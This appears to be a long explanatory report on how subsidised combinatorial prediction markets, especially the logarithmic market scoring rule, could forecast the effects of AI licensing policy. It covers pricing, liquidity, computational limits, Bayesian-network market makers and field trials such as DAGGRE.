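The sponsor loses the most if the rarest row occurs: no early incident, then the law, then major harm. That row starts at 0.0056, so the loss is $10,000 × ln(1 / 0.0056), or about $51,850. A sponsor who couldn't afford this could start the row at 0.02 instead, which would cap its loss at $39,120.

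Starting from informed probabilities also makes the combined market cheaper than separate ones. Three separate markets opening at the example's prices for W, T and H would cost an expected $16,431, against $14,756 for the combined market. The combined market's opening prices already reflect the links between the questions, so there is less new information to pay traders for.

Some descriptions of the LMSR treat the starting value of C as the sponsor's maximum loss, which is correct when every q starts at zero. To start from other probabilities, a sponsor may have to set some q values below zero, and then the maximum loss can be higher than C, as *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) notes in passing. In the example, setting each q_i to b × ln p_i gives the right starting prices and makes C zero, but the sponsor could still lose $51,850.

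### A bet on the licensing law

Suppose a researcher has studied licensing in other dangerous industries and thinks that the chance of major harm with the law in force is 0.20. The market, with b at $10,000, has 0.298. The researcher edits the conditional probability from 0.298 to 0.20, and there are three possible results:

| What happens | Calculation | Researcher's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The law is in force and no major harm occurs | $10,000 × ln(0.80 / 0.702) | +$1,307 |
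| The law is in force and major harm occurs | $10,000 × ln(0.20 / 0.298) | −$3,988 |
| The law is not in force | nothing changes | $0 |

This is a called-off bet like the 20-cent one, but it is larger and its price moves during the purchase. If the true chance is 0.20, as the researcher believes, the bet earns an average of 0.80 × $1,307 − 0.20 × $3,988, or $248, in the futures where the law is in force. The average over all futures is much lower because T has only a 0.22 chance. Someone who made the same edit while the true chance was still 0.298 would lose an average of $271 in the futures where the law is in force.

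The researcher has to deposit the $3,988 they could lose before the market accepts the edit. Otherwise traders could collect if they won and disappear if they lost. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for how far a trader can move a price with given funds. Someone with $1,000 to risk on this question could move the price only as low as 0.270 or as high as 0.365. A researcher with that budget who believed the probability was 0.20 could not move the price there unless other traders also put in money.

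### Why the edit leaves other prices alone

A person who understands industrial licensing may know nothing about Congress. It would be a nuisance if betting on H given T also changed the market's chance that the law passes. Under the LMSR it doesn't, and the profit formula shows why. The researcher gains and loses nothing in any future without the law. Profit is b times the logarithm of new over old, which is zero only if the probability stays the same. So none of the four rows without the law can move:

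| W | T | H | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.0600 | 0.0402 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.0900 | 0.1026 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.0750 | 0.0750 |
| yes | no | no | 0.0750 | 0.0750 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.0056 | 0.0038 |
| no | yes | no | 0.0644 | 0.0734 |
| no | no | yes | 0.0630 | 0.0630 |
| no | no | no | 0.5670 | 0.5670 |

The rows with the law still add up to 0.22, and the chance of harm without the law is still 0.177. Hanson calls this property modularity. He proved that the LMSR has it and that, with three or more outcomes, no other market scoring rule does. In a market with only three outcomes (law and harm, law and no harm, and no law), the researcher's called-off bet under the quadratic rule would lower the chance of the law from 0.220 to 0.213, although the researcher had taken no position on whether it would pass. This happens because the quadratic score depends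 on the whole list of probabilities, while the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, so a change in one part of the list doesn't affect payments in another.

A policy market would quickly run into a limit of modularity. In the table above, the overall chance of W, the early incident, falls from 0.300 to 0.293. In futures with the law, major harm is evidence of an early incident, so making harm less likely there also makes the early incident look less likely. A researcher with no opinion about W could avoid this by making two smaller edits, one to H given both W and T, and the other to H given T without W. Neither would change the chance of W or T. This is more precise, but the trader needs two opinions instead of one.

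### Choosing b

The sponsor has to choose b before trading opens, and Chen and Pennock's survey calls the choice "more art than science". A few dollars swing the price if b is too small, while even heavy trading barely moves it if b is too large. When b was $10,000, the researcher with $1,000 could lower the chance of H given T only to 0.270. If b were $1,000, the same money could lower it to 0.11.

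Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017) analyze this trade-off more rigorously in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, splitting a market's error into three parts. The first arises because traders are few and have imperfect information, and no choice of b will fix it. The second is market-maker bias, which arises because traders dislike risk and stop before the price reaches what they jointly believe, leaving it partly dependent on the starting price. For small b, this bias grows in proportion to b. The third is the error that remains because trading hasn't finished, and it shrinks more slowly with each trade when b is small. A market with many active traders should therefore use a larger b than the bias alone would suggest only if it needs prices to settle quickly, and a market with plenty of time can use a smaller one. The analysis assumes a particular model of traders'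 attitudes to risk, and its formulas require facts about their beliefs that no sponsor has in advance.

Dudík and colleagues also compared one LMSR over a set of mutually exclusive outcomes with a separate market on each outcome. At equal bias, prices in the separate markets took between half and twice as many trades to settle as prices in the single LMSR. So keeping prices consistent doesn't always help them settle in fewer trades, at least in that simple case.

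Another approach lets b grow as people trade. The survey describes a modified LMSR by Othman and colleagues that does this by letting the prices add up to slightly more than 1, in effect charging a fee that pays for the extra liquidity. In a policy market, this would make the probabilities slightly less precise, and the fee would fall on the traders the sponsor is trying to attract.

The choice of b also decides how much an informed person can earn. The table supposes that a yes/no question stands at 0.20 and that a trader correctly moves it to 0.30:

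| b | Sponsor's maximum loss on 20 questions | Trader's deposit | Trader's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $13,863 | $134 | $28 |
| $10,000 | $138,629 | $1,335 | $282 |
| $100,000 | $1,386,294 | $13,353 | $2,817 |

A ten-point error in the chance of a disaster is large, but at a b of $10,000 the market pays only $282 for correcting it. That would cover a few hours of an expert's time, hardly enough for a serious study of licensing. Raising b raises the payment but not the return on the deposit, which is 21% in every row. Money invested at 4% a year from December 2026 until H settles at the beginning of 2032 would earn nearly 22%, so a trader whose deposit earned no interest for those five years would do slightly better by staying out of the market. The sponsor could pay interest on deposits at extra cost. Traders can also take their profit sooner if others come to agree with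 them, but this makes the bet partly one about what other traders will think.

### Market makers and order books

The clearest test of the LMSR comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that in the third season the organisers randomly assigned over 1,300 forecasters to one of two play-money markets on the same 147 questions. One market used an order book and the other an LMSR with a fixed b. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the LMSR market scored 0.211, which was 14% lower than the order-book market's 0.245 (p = 0.024).

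Hanson designed the LMSR for markets with few traders, and the gap seemed widest there. The two markets did about equally well on questions with many traders, and the order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100. The order book also lagged most early in a question's life and had nearly caught up by the end. These patterns are weaker evidence than the main result. The correlation between the gap and the number of traders was only 0.17, and traders chose which questions to bet on, so questions with fewer traders may have differed in other ways.

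The advantage would probably be bigger for a question like H given T, which might attract perhaps five traders instead of the 74 on a typical question in the LMSR market. However, the tournament's questions usually closed within months. It also used play money, so a sponsor can't tell from its results whether the extra accuracy was worth the subsidy.

The same study also covers the following season, when the organisers ran an LMSR market for the top 2% of forecasters. The market's prices were too close to 50%. Moving them further from 50%, using a formula the researchers had fitted to the previous season, improved the score from 0.173 to 0.161. The researchers note that a smaller b might have had a similar effect, which fits the bias in Dudík and colleagues' model.

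Commercial exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi use order books instead, though Polymarket began with an automated market maker. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for this preference. An exchange with thousands of markets would have to subsidise every one. Human market makers can change their quotes when news breaks, whereas the cost function is fixed once the market opens. American derivatives rules also assume an order book. One of the researchers works for Kalshi, but the cost argument is hard to dispute. An exchange that relies on fees has no reason to subsidise a question that few people want to bet on, though a sponsor who wants the answer does.

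Gu and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the LMSR. In an LMSR market, a forecaster who moves the price to a better forecast earns an expected profit that matches the gain in accuracy. An order book doesn't guarantee this, because the profit depends on which offers are available and how much the forecaster bets. They cite a leaderboard on which several AI systems forecast better than the market but all lost money. This is a defect for a sponsor who wants to pay for accuracy, though Gu and colleagues derive a betting strategy that corrects much of it when enough offers are available.

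### Who might pay

Empiricrafting's 2026 newsletter post *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* calls on AI labs, big technology companies and philanthropists to pay for markets on questions such as employment in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. It argues that firms, students and governments are already making decisions that depend on the answers, while few forecasters have a strong enough incentive to work them out in detail. Official statistics would settle most of the contracts. A policy market could use the same sponsors and add the licensing law as a condition.

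A sponsor can get trading started by staking money on both sides of a contract, which risks losses, or by paying people to post offers in an order book. The writers prefer the second, which Polymarket already allows. The difference matters for narrow questions, because payments for offers go to the people who post them, whether or not they know anything about AI accidents. The LMSR's subsidy goes, on balance, to people who improve the forecast, and the sponsor keeps the money if nobody does. However, payments for offers can attract professional traders who already use the exchange, while a new LMSR market would have to attract its own traders.

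Nobody knows how much money is enough, as the post acknowledges. A Metaculus employee's comment on the post gives one reference point. Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, runs a tournament on AI and jobs with a $35,000 prize pool, $30,000 of it for accuracy, and also pays some professional forecasters. If a sponsor set $35,000 as the maximum loss on 20 yes/no questions, b would be about $2,500, and correcting that ten-point error would earn a trader $71 on average.

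AI labs are awkward sponsors for a market on AI licensing because, although they have the money and some of the best information, they also have a stake in whether the law passes. Under the LMSR, sponsors can't set whatever price they like, because anyone can trade against it and profit. But they choose the questions, their wording and the starting probabilities, which may hardly move in a market with few traders. Another reader of the Empiricrafting post worried that money from a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a price that implies confidence but adds no new information.

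### Will informed traders come?

A subsidy gives informed people a reason to trade, but they still have to notice the market, understand its rules and find the payment worth their time. People now trade billions of dollars a month on Kalshi and Polymarket. Yet according to figures in Asterisk, volume in the markets the author judged useful has not grown since late 2024, and those markets have not become more accurate since early 2025. The boom in sports and crypto betting has done little for them so far, though the author allows that bettors may need more time to move on to more useful questions.

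More money in a market doesn't reliably improve its forecasts. One analysis found that among markets lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of its sample, those with more trading were more accurate. It found no significant relationship for shorter markets. A market on a licensing question would run for years, so the result for longer markets is the relevant one, and it is mildly encouraging. But these were ordinary markets that became busy because people cared about them. A subsidy might increase trading without increasing interest, in which case the result wouldn't apply.

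The tournament results suggest that a sponsor with $138,600 might do better to set a lower b and spend part of the budget on finding 50 good forecasters, paying them for their time, and letting them trade. Their pay wouldn't depend on whether the licensing law passes, and the market would still combine their edits into one consistent set of probabilities. In the fourth season, a market of 122 top forecasters scored 0.173 and one of 404 ordinary forecasters scored 0.215, a bigger gap than the one between the LMSR and the order book. The top forecasters had earned their places with good results in earlier seasons rather than being assigned at random, but a sponsor would choose forecasters the same way. Averaging teams' forecasts without a market worked about as well as the LMSR markets.

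## Computing prices over millions of combinations

Good forecasters can't help a market much if its software can't keep up with their trades. Any edit can change many other probabilities, and the joint distribution has one for each combination of answers, or 1,048,576 for 20 yes/no questions and about 10^30 for 100. At 8 bytes per probability, storing them all takes 8 megabytes for 20 questions, 8.6 gigabytes for 30 and 8.8 terabytes for 40. A market covering twenty AI policies and twenty outcomes would need 40 questions.

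### The market maker's jobs

Laskey and colleagues set out the tasks the program has to perform. Four matter most here, where a "state" is one full combination of answers:

- **Quote a price.** The program adds up the probabilities of every state in which a bet wins. For a conditional price it then divides by the probability of the condition.
- **Process an edit.** It rescales the probabilities of the affected states and records the trader's gain or loss in each one.
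- **Check that the trader can pay.** A trader's balance differs from state to state. The program has to find the lowest balance and refuse any edit that would take it below zero.
- **Settle.** When the answer to a question becomes known, the program deletes the states that the answer rules out and rescales the rest. If the judges settle W, the early incident, as yes, four of the eight states remain.

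A spreadsheet can do all of this for W, T and H. With 40 questions, a program that goes through the list row by row has to visit about a trillion rows for each job and keep a separate list of balances for every trader.

### Why exact prices are hard to compute

The LMSR gives each state a weight of e^(q/b), and the price of a bet is the share of the total weight that belongs to states in which the bet pays off. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that computing this price is #P-hard, even if traders may bet only on pairs of events, such as "W or T".

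The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems that ask how many solutions there are, where any proposed solution is quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. A method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any #P-hard problem. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

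The proof uses a market to count combinations. Suppose the task is to count how many of the eight combinations of W, T and H make both "W or T" and "T or H" true. The market starts with a weight of 1 on every combination. A trader buys enough contracts on "W or T" to multiply the weight of every combination where it holds by 8, then does the same with "T or H". With b at $10,000, each purchase is 20,794 contracts.

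| States in which | Number of states | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| both statements are true | 5 | 64 | 320 |
| exactly one is true | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| neither is true | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 337. Dividing by 64 gives 5.27, which rounds down to 5, the right answer. Rounding down works because the multiplier equals the number of states, so all the failing states together weigh less than one successful state. Anyone can work out the total from the buyer's bill, which is $10,000 × ln(337 / 8), or $37,406. The same method works for any list of such statements about N questions, with a multiplier of 2^N. A program that could always calculate the bill quickly could therefore quickly count the solutions to any such list, a problem known to be #P-hard.

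The theorem describes the worst case over every possible pattern of trades, including contrived ones like these, so a particular market may be much easier to price. The difficulty also comes from using a market maker. Chen and colleagues show that pricing bets on a ranking, such as "horse A finishes third", is #P-hard for a market maker, but a program can match willing buyers and sellers of the same bets in polynomial time. An exchange could therefore match bets on the order in which ten countries adopt licensing, if enough people wanted to place them.

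### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger reason for pessimism. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) defines it as the claim that solving a Boolean satisfiability problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Solving one means determining whether any set of yes/no answers makes every statement in a list true. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refute the hypothesis. The one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions, and its running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n, the number of yes/no variables.

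So nobody can now cite the hypothesis to show that exact pricing must take exponential time. The 2008 result still stands, because its proof never used the hypothesis and the new running time can still be far longer than polynomial. Nothing has changed yet for anyone building a market. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Pricing would also need a further step, because a price depends on a weighted count.

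### Storing the distribution as a network

Most questions in a large market have little direct bearing on one another, so their joint probabilities can be stored compactly in a Bayesian network. This is a graph that records which questions depend directly on which, with a small table of probabilities for each question. Laskey and colleagues give an example with 18 environmental questions from SciCast, a public forecasting market. Listing every combination of answers would take over 200 billion probabilities, while the network needs about 1,500.

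Two more invented questions turn the licensing example into a small network:

- **R:** by the end of 2030, one of six named American companies releases a model abroad at least 90 days before releasing it in the United States. The chance is 0.50 with the licensing law and 0.20 without it.
- **F:** by the end of 2028, the European Commission fines a developer under the EU AI Act. The chance is 0.60 after an early serious incident and 0.10 otherwise.

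The network has links from W to T, from W and T to H, from T to R, and from W to F. It needs 11 probabilities, compared with 31 for the full list of 32 states, because it assumes that some variables are conditionally independent. For example, it assumes that once a forecaster knows whether the law is in force, learning whether the early incident happened would not change their forecast of releases abroad.

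The program calculates with the network using a junction tree, which sorts the questions into overlapping groups called cliques. Here the cliques are {T, R}, {W, T, H} and {W, F}. Each clique has a table of probabilities, and neighbouring cliques share a question. To find the probability of any state, the program multiplies the state's entries in the clique tables and divides by the probabilities of its answers to the shared questions. The probability that all five answers are yes is 0.11 × 0.06 × 0.18 / (0.22 × 0.30), or 0.018.

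Suppose a trader hears that several companies plan to launch in London first, and raises the probability of R from 0.266 to 0.40. The program then works along the tree:

1. In the {T, R} table, it multiplies the rows with R by 0.40 / 0.266 and the rows without R by 0.60 / 0.734.
2. The rows with T now add up to 0.255 instead of 0.22, because releases abroad are more likely if the law exists.
3. In the {W, T, H} table, it multiplies the rows with T by 0.255 / 0.22 and the rows without T by 0.745 / 0.78. The chance of an early incident rises from 0.300 to 0.317, and the chance of major harm from 0.204 to 0.208.
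4. In the {W, F} table, it rescales the rows to match the new chance of W. The chance of a European fine rises from 0.250 to 0.259.

The trader gains $4,080 if R happens and loses $2,016 if it doesn't, however the other four questions resolve. The chance of major harm given the law remains 0.298.

The cost of an update depends mainly on the largest clique, because each question added to a clique doubles its table. For 100 yes/no questions, the tables hold at most this many numbers:

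| Questions in the largest clique | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3,072 |
| 10 | 93,184 |
| 20 | 85 million |
| 30 | 76 billion |

### Which bets a network can accept

Pennock and Xia (2011), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, worked out which bets leave a network's shape unchanged, and called them structure-preserving. The network has to be "decomposable", which means that any two questions that feed directly into a third are also linked to each other. In the example, W and T both feed into H, and W is linked to T. Without that link, even a plain bet on H would generally create a connection between W and T that the network could not represent, because raising the chance of harm adds weight to the combinations of W and T that make harm likely.

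In a decomposable network, any bet on questions within one clique is structure-preserving, and the program can update the prices in polynomial time. Some bets that span more than one clique are also structure-preserving, but checking whether an arbitrary bet qualifies is a hard problem. Pennock and Xia point out that a sponsor can do this checking in advance.

A trader might believe that a European fine would make American companies less keen to launch in Europe first, and want to bet on R given F, but no clique contains both questions. Pennock and Xia suggest replacing such a bet with the closest one the network can store. Laskey and colleagues rejected such approximations because traders could end up holding bets they never wanted. They instead added a link between R and F. This creates a loop through T and W, so the junction tree needs one more link, between T and F. The cliques become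 {W, T, H}, {W, T, F} and {T, R, F}, and the tables grow from 16 numbers to 24.

SciCast let traders add links in this way, but the minimum bet rose with the extra computation required. Removing a link is harder, because someone has to set the probabilities so that the two questions are exactly independent, and no trader profits from doing that. In a long-running market, links could build up until the program can't handle any more.

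In *We Can Do Low-Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets!*, an Overcoming Bias post from around 2012, Hanson conceded that "our real best-answers" don't fit a network with small cliques. A reader added that US election results depend on one another so heavily that a network without room for enough links could produce very strange forecasts. AI policy may have the same problem. A serious incident could influence laws in several countries, company behaviour and public opinion at once. Representing this takes fairly little extra memory, because adding W to every clique only doubles the tables. The tables grow much more when an outcome depends directly on many policies. If H depended on 25 laws, its clique would need a table of 67 million numbers.

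### Finding the most a trader can lose

Collecting a separate deposit for the maximum loss on each bet ties up far more money than necessary. Take the researcher who lowered the chance of H given T from 0.298 to 0.20, and suppose the same person also thinks the law is more likely than the market does, and raises T from 0.22 to 0.30:

| What happens | Bet on H given T | Bet on T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
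| The law is in force and major harm occurs | −$3,988 | +$3,102 | −$886 |
| The law is in force and no major harm occurs | +$1,307 | +$3,102 | +$4,409 |
| The law is not in force | $0 | −$1,082 | −$1,082 |

Two separate deposits would come to $5,070, but the researcher can't lose more than $1,082. Asset reuse lets traders back new bets with money their earlier bets are certain to return. It matters most for people who compare policies. Suppose a trader bets on major harm under each of four rival versions of a licensing law, with stakes of 20, 25, 30 and 35 cents. Congress can pass at most one version, so the trader will get at least three stakes back. The trader can lose at most 35 cents, but without asset reuse the market holds $1.10.

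To allow this, the program has to find the state in which the trader's combined bets do worst. It can't add up the worst results of the individual bets, because those may not all be possible at once. In the table, the bet on harm does worst if the law passes, and the bet on the law does worst if it fails. With bets on dozens of linked questions, the program may have to consider an enormous number of combinations.

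*Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) shows that a junction tree can solve this problem too. The program keeps a tree of balances for each trader. It finds the lowest balance in each clique for every answer to the shared question, then passes those minimums along the tree. Traders can also use the result to see in advance how far they can move a price. In the paper's demonstration, a trader called Joe starts with 10 points and makes two edits. The second raises a probability from 0.59 to 0.99, just under his limit of 0.9928, and leaves him with 0.7 points in his worst case.

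Storing a full tree for every trader is wasteful, since most people bet on only a few questions. Laskey and colleagues therefore stored only the questions each person had traded. In simulated tournaments of 16 to 64 teams, the full-tree method took about eight times as long as their best alternative and used about six times as much memory. SciCast used a simpler alternative, which tries every combination of the questions that appear in more than one group of a trader's bets. This becomes impractical when someone makes a chain of 20 linked bets, because the program has to check over a million combinations. SciCast then ignored some of the overlap, which could never make a trader go broke but sometimes led the program to reject bets the trader could afford.

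### How large these markets have become

Laskey and colleagues report that their methods easily supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with over 10,000. Sun and colleagues tested random networks of 30 to 960 yes/no questions and found that update speed depended mainly on treewidth, which measures the size of the largest clique, and little on the number of questions. Updates were quick at a treewidth of 10 and noticeably slower at 20.

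They also simulated a market that rejects any edit arriving while an earlier one is still being processed. On a 37-question network, the program took 0.3 seconds per edit, and the market rejected about 4% of edits at 8 a minute and about 14% at 30 a minute. They expected a queue to cut these rejections by at least half. Intrade, then a popular prediction market, averaged 13 trades a minute on Super Tuesday in the US primaries, and a market on AI licensing would probably get fewer than 8 edits a minute. Computing speed is therefore unlikely to stop a sponsor from running a market with several hundred policy questions, as long as the cliques stay small.

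### Selling a fixed list of contracts

A sponsor can limit what people may buy instead of simplifying the distribution. Suppose the market sells only three contracts: W, T, and "W and T". In the four possible cases, they pay (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 1). Prices of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15 are an average of these four sets of payments, with weights of 0.63, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.15. If prices are not a weighted average of the payments, somebody can make a guaranteed profit. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull, a solid shape with the four sets of payments as its corners.

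After each trade, the program finds the point p in this shape that maximises

q · p − b × R(p)

where q lists the number of each contract sold and R is a fixed bowl-shaped function that stops prices from jumping to a corner. This is a convex optimisation problem, so it has no false peaks to trap the program. Laskey and colleagues credit the general theory to Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, who proved in 2013 that any market maker meeting a few reasonable conditions has to use a convex cost function. The LMSR is the special case in which the contracts cover every state and R(p) is the sum of p × ln p.

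The method is efficient only when the shape has a simple description. The number of corners can grow as fast as the number of states, and a long list of overlapping contracts may produce a shape too complicated to search. The list must also include the contracts needed to answer the analyst's question. For example, estimating the chance of harm given the law requires contracts on both T and "H and T".

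### Removing contradictions after each trade

Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock proposed a compromise in 2012, which Laskey and colleagues summarise. A program splits the contracts into small groups, prices each group separately, which is quick, and then looks for contradictions between groups. Suppose T costs 22 cents and "W and T" costs 25. A trader could sell "W and T" and buy T for a certain profit of at least 3 cents, because T pays out whenever "W and T" does. This is called arbitrage. The program makes the trade itself until the two prices agree, rather than waiting for a trader to notice. There are far too many possible contradictions to list in advance, so the program searches for pricing rules that are being broken and adds them as it finds them, a technique called constraint generation. The researchers later used the method in a large market on US elections.

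Constraint generation removes only some arbitrage, and prices can also be out of date without contradicting one another. Suppose the program prices T and "H and T" in different groups, and news from Congress raises T from 0.22 to 0.40. If nobody trades "H and T", its price stays at 0.0656, which is still logically consistent with the price of T. But the chance of harm given the law, which is the price of "H and T" divided by the price of T, drops from 0.298 to 0.164. A legislator would see the forecast chance of harm under the law fall by almost half, when traders had learned only that the law was more likely to pass. With a single joint distribution, "H and T" would rise along with T, and the conditional forecast would stay the same. A sponsor using this method should therefore put each policy in the same group as the outcomes that analysts want to condition on it.

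### Estimating prices by sampling

A program can also estimate a bet's price by randomly drawing thousands of complete sets of answers according to the market's current probabilities and counting how often the bet wins. Predictalot, a public market on a college basketball tournament, used this approach in 2010. The tournament has 63 matches and about 9.2 × 10^18 possible results.

Sampling allows almost any bet, but it is inaccurate for conditions that rarely occur. Out of 10,000 random states in the licensing example, about 2,200 include the law, so the estimate of H given T has a typical error of about 1 percentage point. If the law had a 1% chance, only about 100 states would include it, and the typical error would be nearly 5 points, as large as many policy effects an analyst might hope to detect. Traders who could calculate the price more accurately could also profit from these errors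 at the sponsor's expense. Drawing the states can also be hard if the distribution has no simple structure.

### A geometric test for easy bets

*Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (Hossain, Wang and Yu, 2024) gives a general way to tell which types of bet are manageable. The test uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of outcomes that a set of bets can divide in every possible way. For example, bets that a law takes effect within some range of dates have a VC dimension of 2. For any two dates, a range can include both, neither, or either one alone, but no range can include the first and last of three dates without the middle one.

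If the VC dimension stays below a fixed limit as the market grows, the program can quote prices and process trades without visiting every outcome. With n outcomes, the number of steps for a bet on a range of one number is proportional to log n. A bet on ranges of two numbers, such as a date and an amount of damage, takes at most about √n steps. For a million outcomes, that is roughly 20 and 1,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. The quadratic scoring rule is much faster than the LMSR for two numbers, but under it a bet on harm given the law can change the market's probability of the law itself.

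For general combinations of K yes/no questions, the VC dimension has no fixed limit. Hossain and colleagues derive a lower bound for these bets that is proportional to the number of outcomes, 2^K, and call it information-theoretic. Bounds of that kind don't rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the October algorithms don't automatically overturn this one. But such bounds usually apply to a particular model of how the program works, so this one doesn't prove that every pricing method needs exponential time.

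### What inconsistent prices cost on Polymarket

Polymarket avoids most of these computing problems by using order books and leaving it to traders to correct contradictions. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated how much traders earned by doing so. They studied markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025, and found total profits of about $40 million:

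| Contradiction | Profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one question cost less than $1 together | $5.9 million |
| "Yes" and "no" on one question sell for more than $1 together | $4.7 million |
| Prices of rival outcomes in one market don't add up to $1 | $29.0 million |
| Prices in two linked markets contradict each other | about $95,000 |

Nearly all the money came from very simple errors. A market maker that held one distribution over the rival outcomes would have prevented them. Other traders paid for these profits, which went to people who spotted mistakes quickly and didn't need to know anything about the events. The most successful account made just over $2 million from 4,049 transactions. The total may be too high, because the researchers counted purchases up to about an hour apart as one trade, and some of the profit could have come from prices moving in the trader's favour between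 purchases.

The figure for linked markets is small partly because the search was narrow. The researchers compared only markets with the same topic and closing date, and counted only strict logical links, such as those between the winner of an election and the winning margin. They checked 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election, using a language model to find possible links, and found 13 that qualified. They left looser links, such as between winning a semi-final and winning the final, for later work. Most links in AI policy are looser still. A serious incident makes a licensing law more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so if the law's price doesn't react to an incident, a trader can't make a certain profit by correcting it.

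### What a policy analyst cannot ask

Each way of making the computation manageable rules out some questions:

| Method | What the analyst gives up |
|---|---|
| Full list of states | Markets with more than about 30 questions |
| Separate groups of about 20 questions | The chance of an outcome in one group given a policy in another |
| Bayesian network | Traders' views on links between questions in different cliques |
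| Fixed list of contracts | Any combination that the available contracts can't express |
| Constraint generation | Conditional forecasts across groups that stay up to date |
| Sampling | Precise forecasts for policies that are unlikely to pass |
| Bets on ranges of one or two numbers | Conditions that combine many yes/no questions |

The Bayesian network's limit is the easiest to overlook, because the program still gives probabilities for questions nobody could bet on. An analyst might want to know whether the licensing law works less well if companies launch their models abroad first. In the five-question network, the chance of major harm is 0.298 given the law, and also 0.298 given both the law and an early launch abroad. The two would be equal whatever traders believed, because the network has no direct link between R and H. The analyst could easily mistake this for a finding that launches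 abroad don't matter. Putting W, T, H and R in one clique would let traders bet on the question, but would need one table of 16 numbers instead of two tables totaling 12.

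## Trials of combinatorial markets

Software can price a market with hundreds of linked questions, but people also have to bet on the links, and bet well. Researchers have tested this in laboratories and on public websites, using markets on elections, world events, science and sport. The results are a rough guide to what a market on AI policy could achieve.

### Laboratory tests

An experimenter can invent a set of linked events, give each participant different information about them, and measure how close the group comes to the right probabilities. Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009), in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, did this with yes/no variables, only a few of which were related. In one setting, three people dealt with three variables, which have eight combinations. In the other, six people dealt with eight variables, which have 256. The researchers compared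 several ways of getting a forecast from the group:

- simple markets, one for each variable
- a combinatorial call market, which collects orders on any combination and matches them all at once
- a combinatorial market maker of the kind Hanson designed
- individuals who reported their probabilities alone and earned a reward from a scoring rule
- two formulas for merging those individual reports.

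The larger setting is closer to a policy market because it has far more combinations than people.

Hanson, who invented the LMSR market maker, writes in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that "lab experiments have confirmed feasibility and accuracy" for spaces of up to millions of numbers. That is a generous reading of an experiment that stopped at 256 states. In a laboratory experiment that Paul Healy, Ledyard and others published in 2010, the LMSR was much less accurate than an ordinary two-sided market in a simple setting with few traders. When the information was complex, the two-sided market was less accurate than a poll in which people revised their answers after seeing the group's. The LMSR result conflicts with a randomised trial that Atanasov and colleagues reported, in which the LMSR beat an order book, though that trial had over 1,300 forecasters and questions that ran for months.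 A market on AI licensing would have few traders and complex information, so its sponsor should try a poll as well.

Powell, Hanson, Laskey and Twardy (2013) compared an ordinary market with a combinatorial one on a more lifelike task, a murder mystery. Participants bet on the murderer's characteristics and changed their forecasts as clues came out. A Bayesian network had generated the story, so the researchers could calculate the best possible forecast from the same clues and compare the market prices with it.

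A similar experiment would suit AI policy. The experimenter could invent a country, decide how its licensing law affects accidents, and distribute clues among the traders. Unlike in a real market, the experimenter would know both the conditional probabilities and the law's true effect, and so could check how often people who read the prices confuse the two.

### DAGGRE, 2011–2013

In 2003, Hanson hoped to demonstrate a combinatorial market on Middle East politics, but the Pentagon cancelled the project after senators objected to betting on terrorism. In 2012, the public could trade in a combinatorial market on a play-money site called DAGGRE. A team at George Mason University ran the site with money from IARPA, as part of the same research programme as the forecasting tournament.

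According to Laskey and colleagues, DAGGRE opened in October 2011 as an ordinary market and added conditional bets a year later. It had about 100 questions open at any time, usually on world events 1 to 12 months away. More than 3,000 people made at least one forecast, but on an average day about 20 people made a total of about 80 forecasts.

Hanson's blog post *Combo Markets, Live!* describes a conditional bet in which a forecaster could assume that Syria would use chemical or biological weapons, then edit the chance that foreign armies would fight there. This is similar in form to a question about a law, since the condition is a government's decision. To keep the computation manageable, the team limited which estimates people could edit under which assumptions.

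DAGGRE divided $3,000 a month in gift cards among participants according to how active they were. A reader of the post complained that this rewarded betting on easy questions. In *At Loooooong Last*, Hanson admitted that the market used play money, excluded foreigners and paid for activity instead of accuracy, and so gave "less reason for you to believe these prices".

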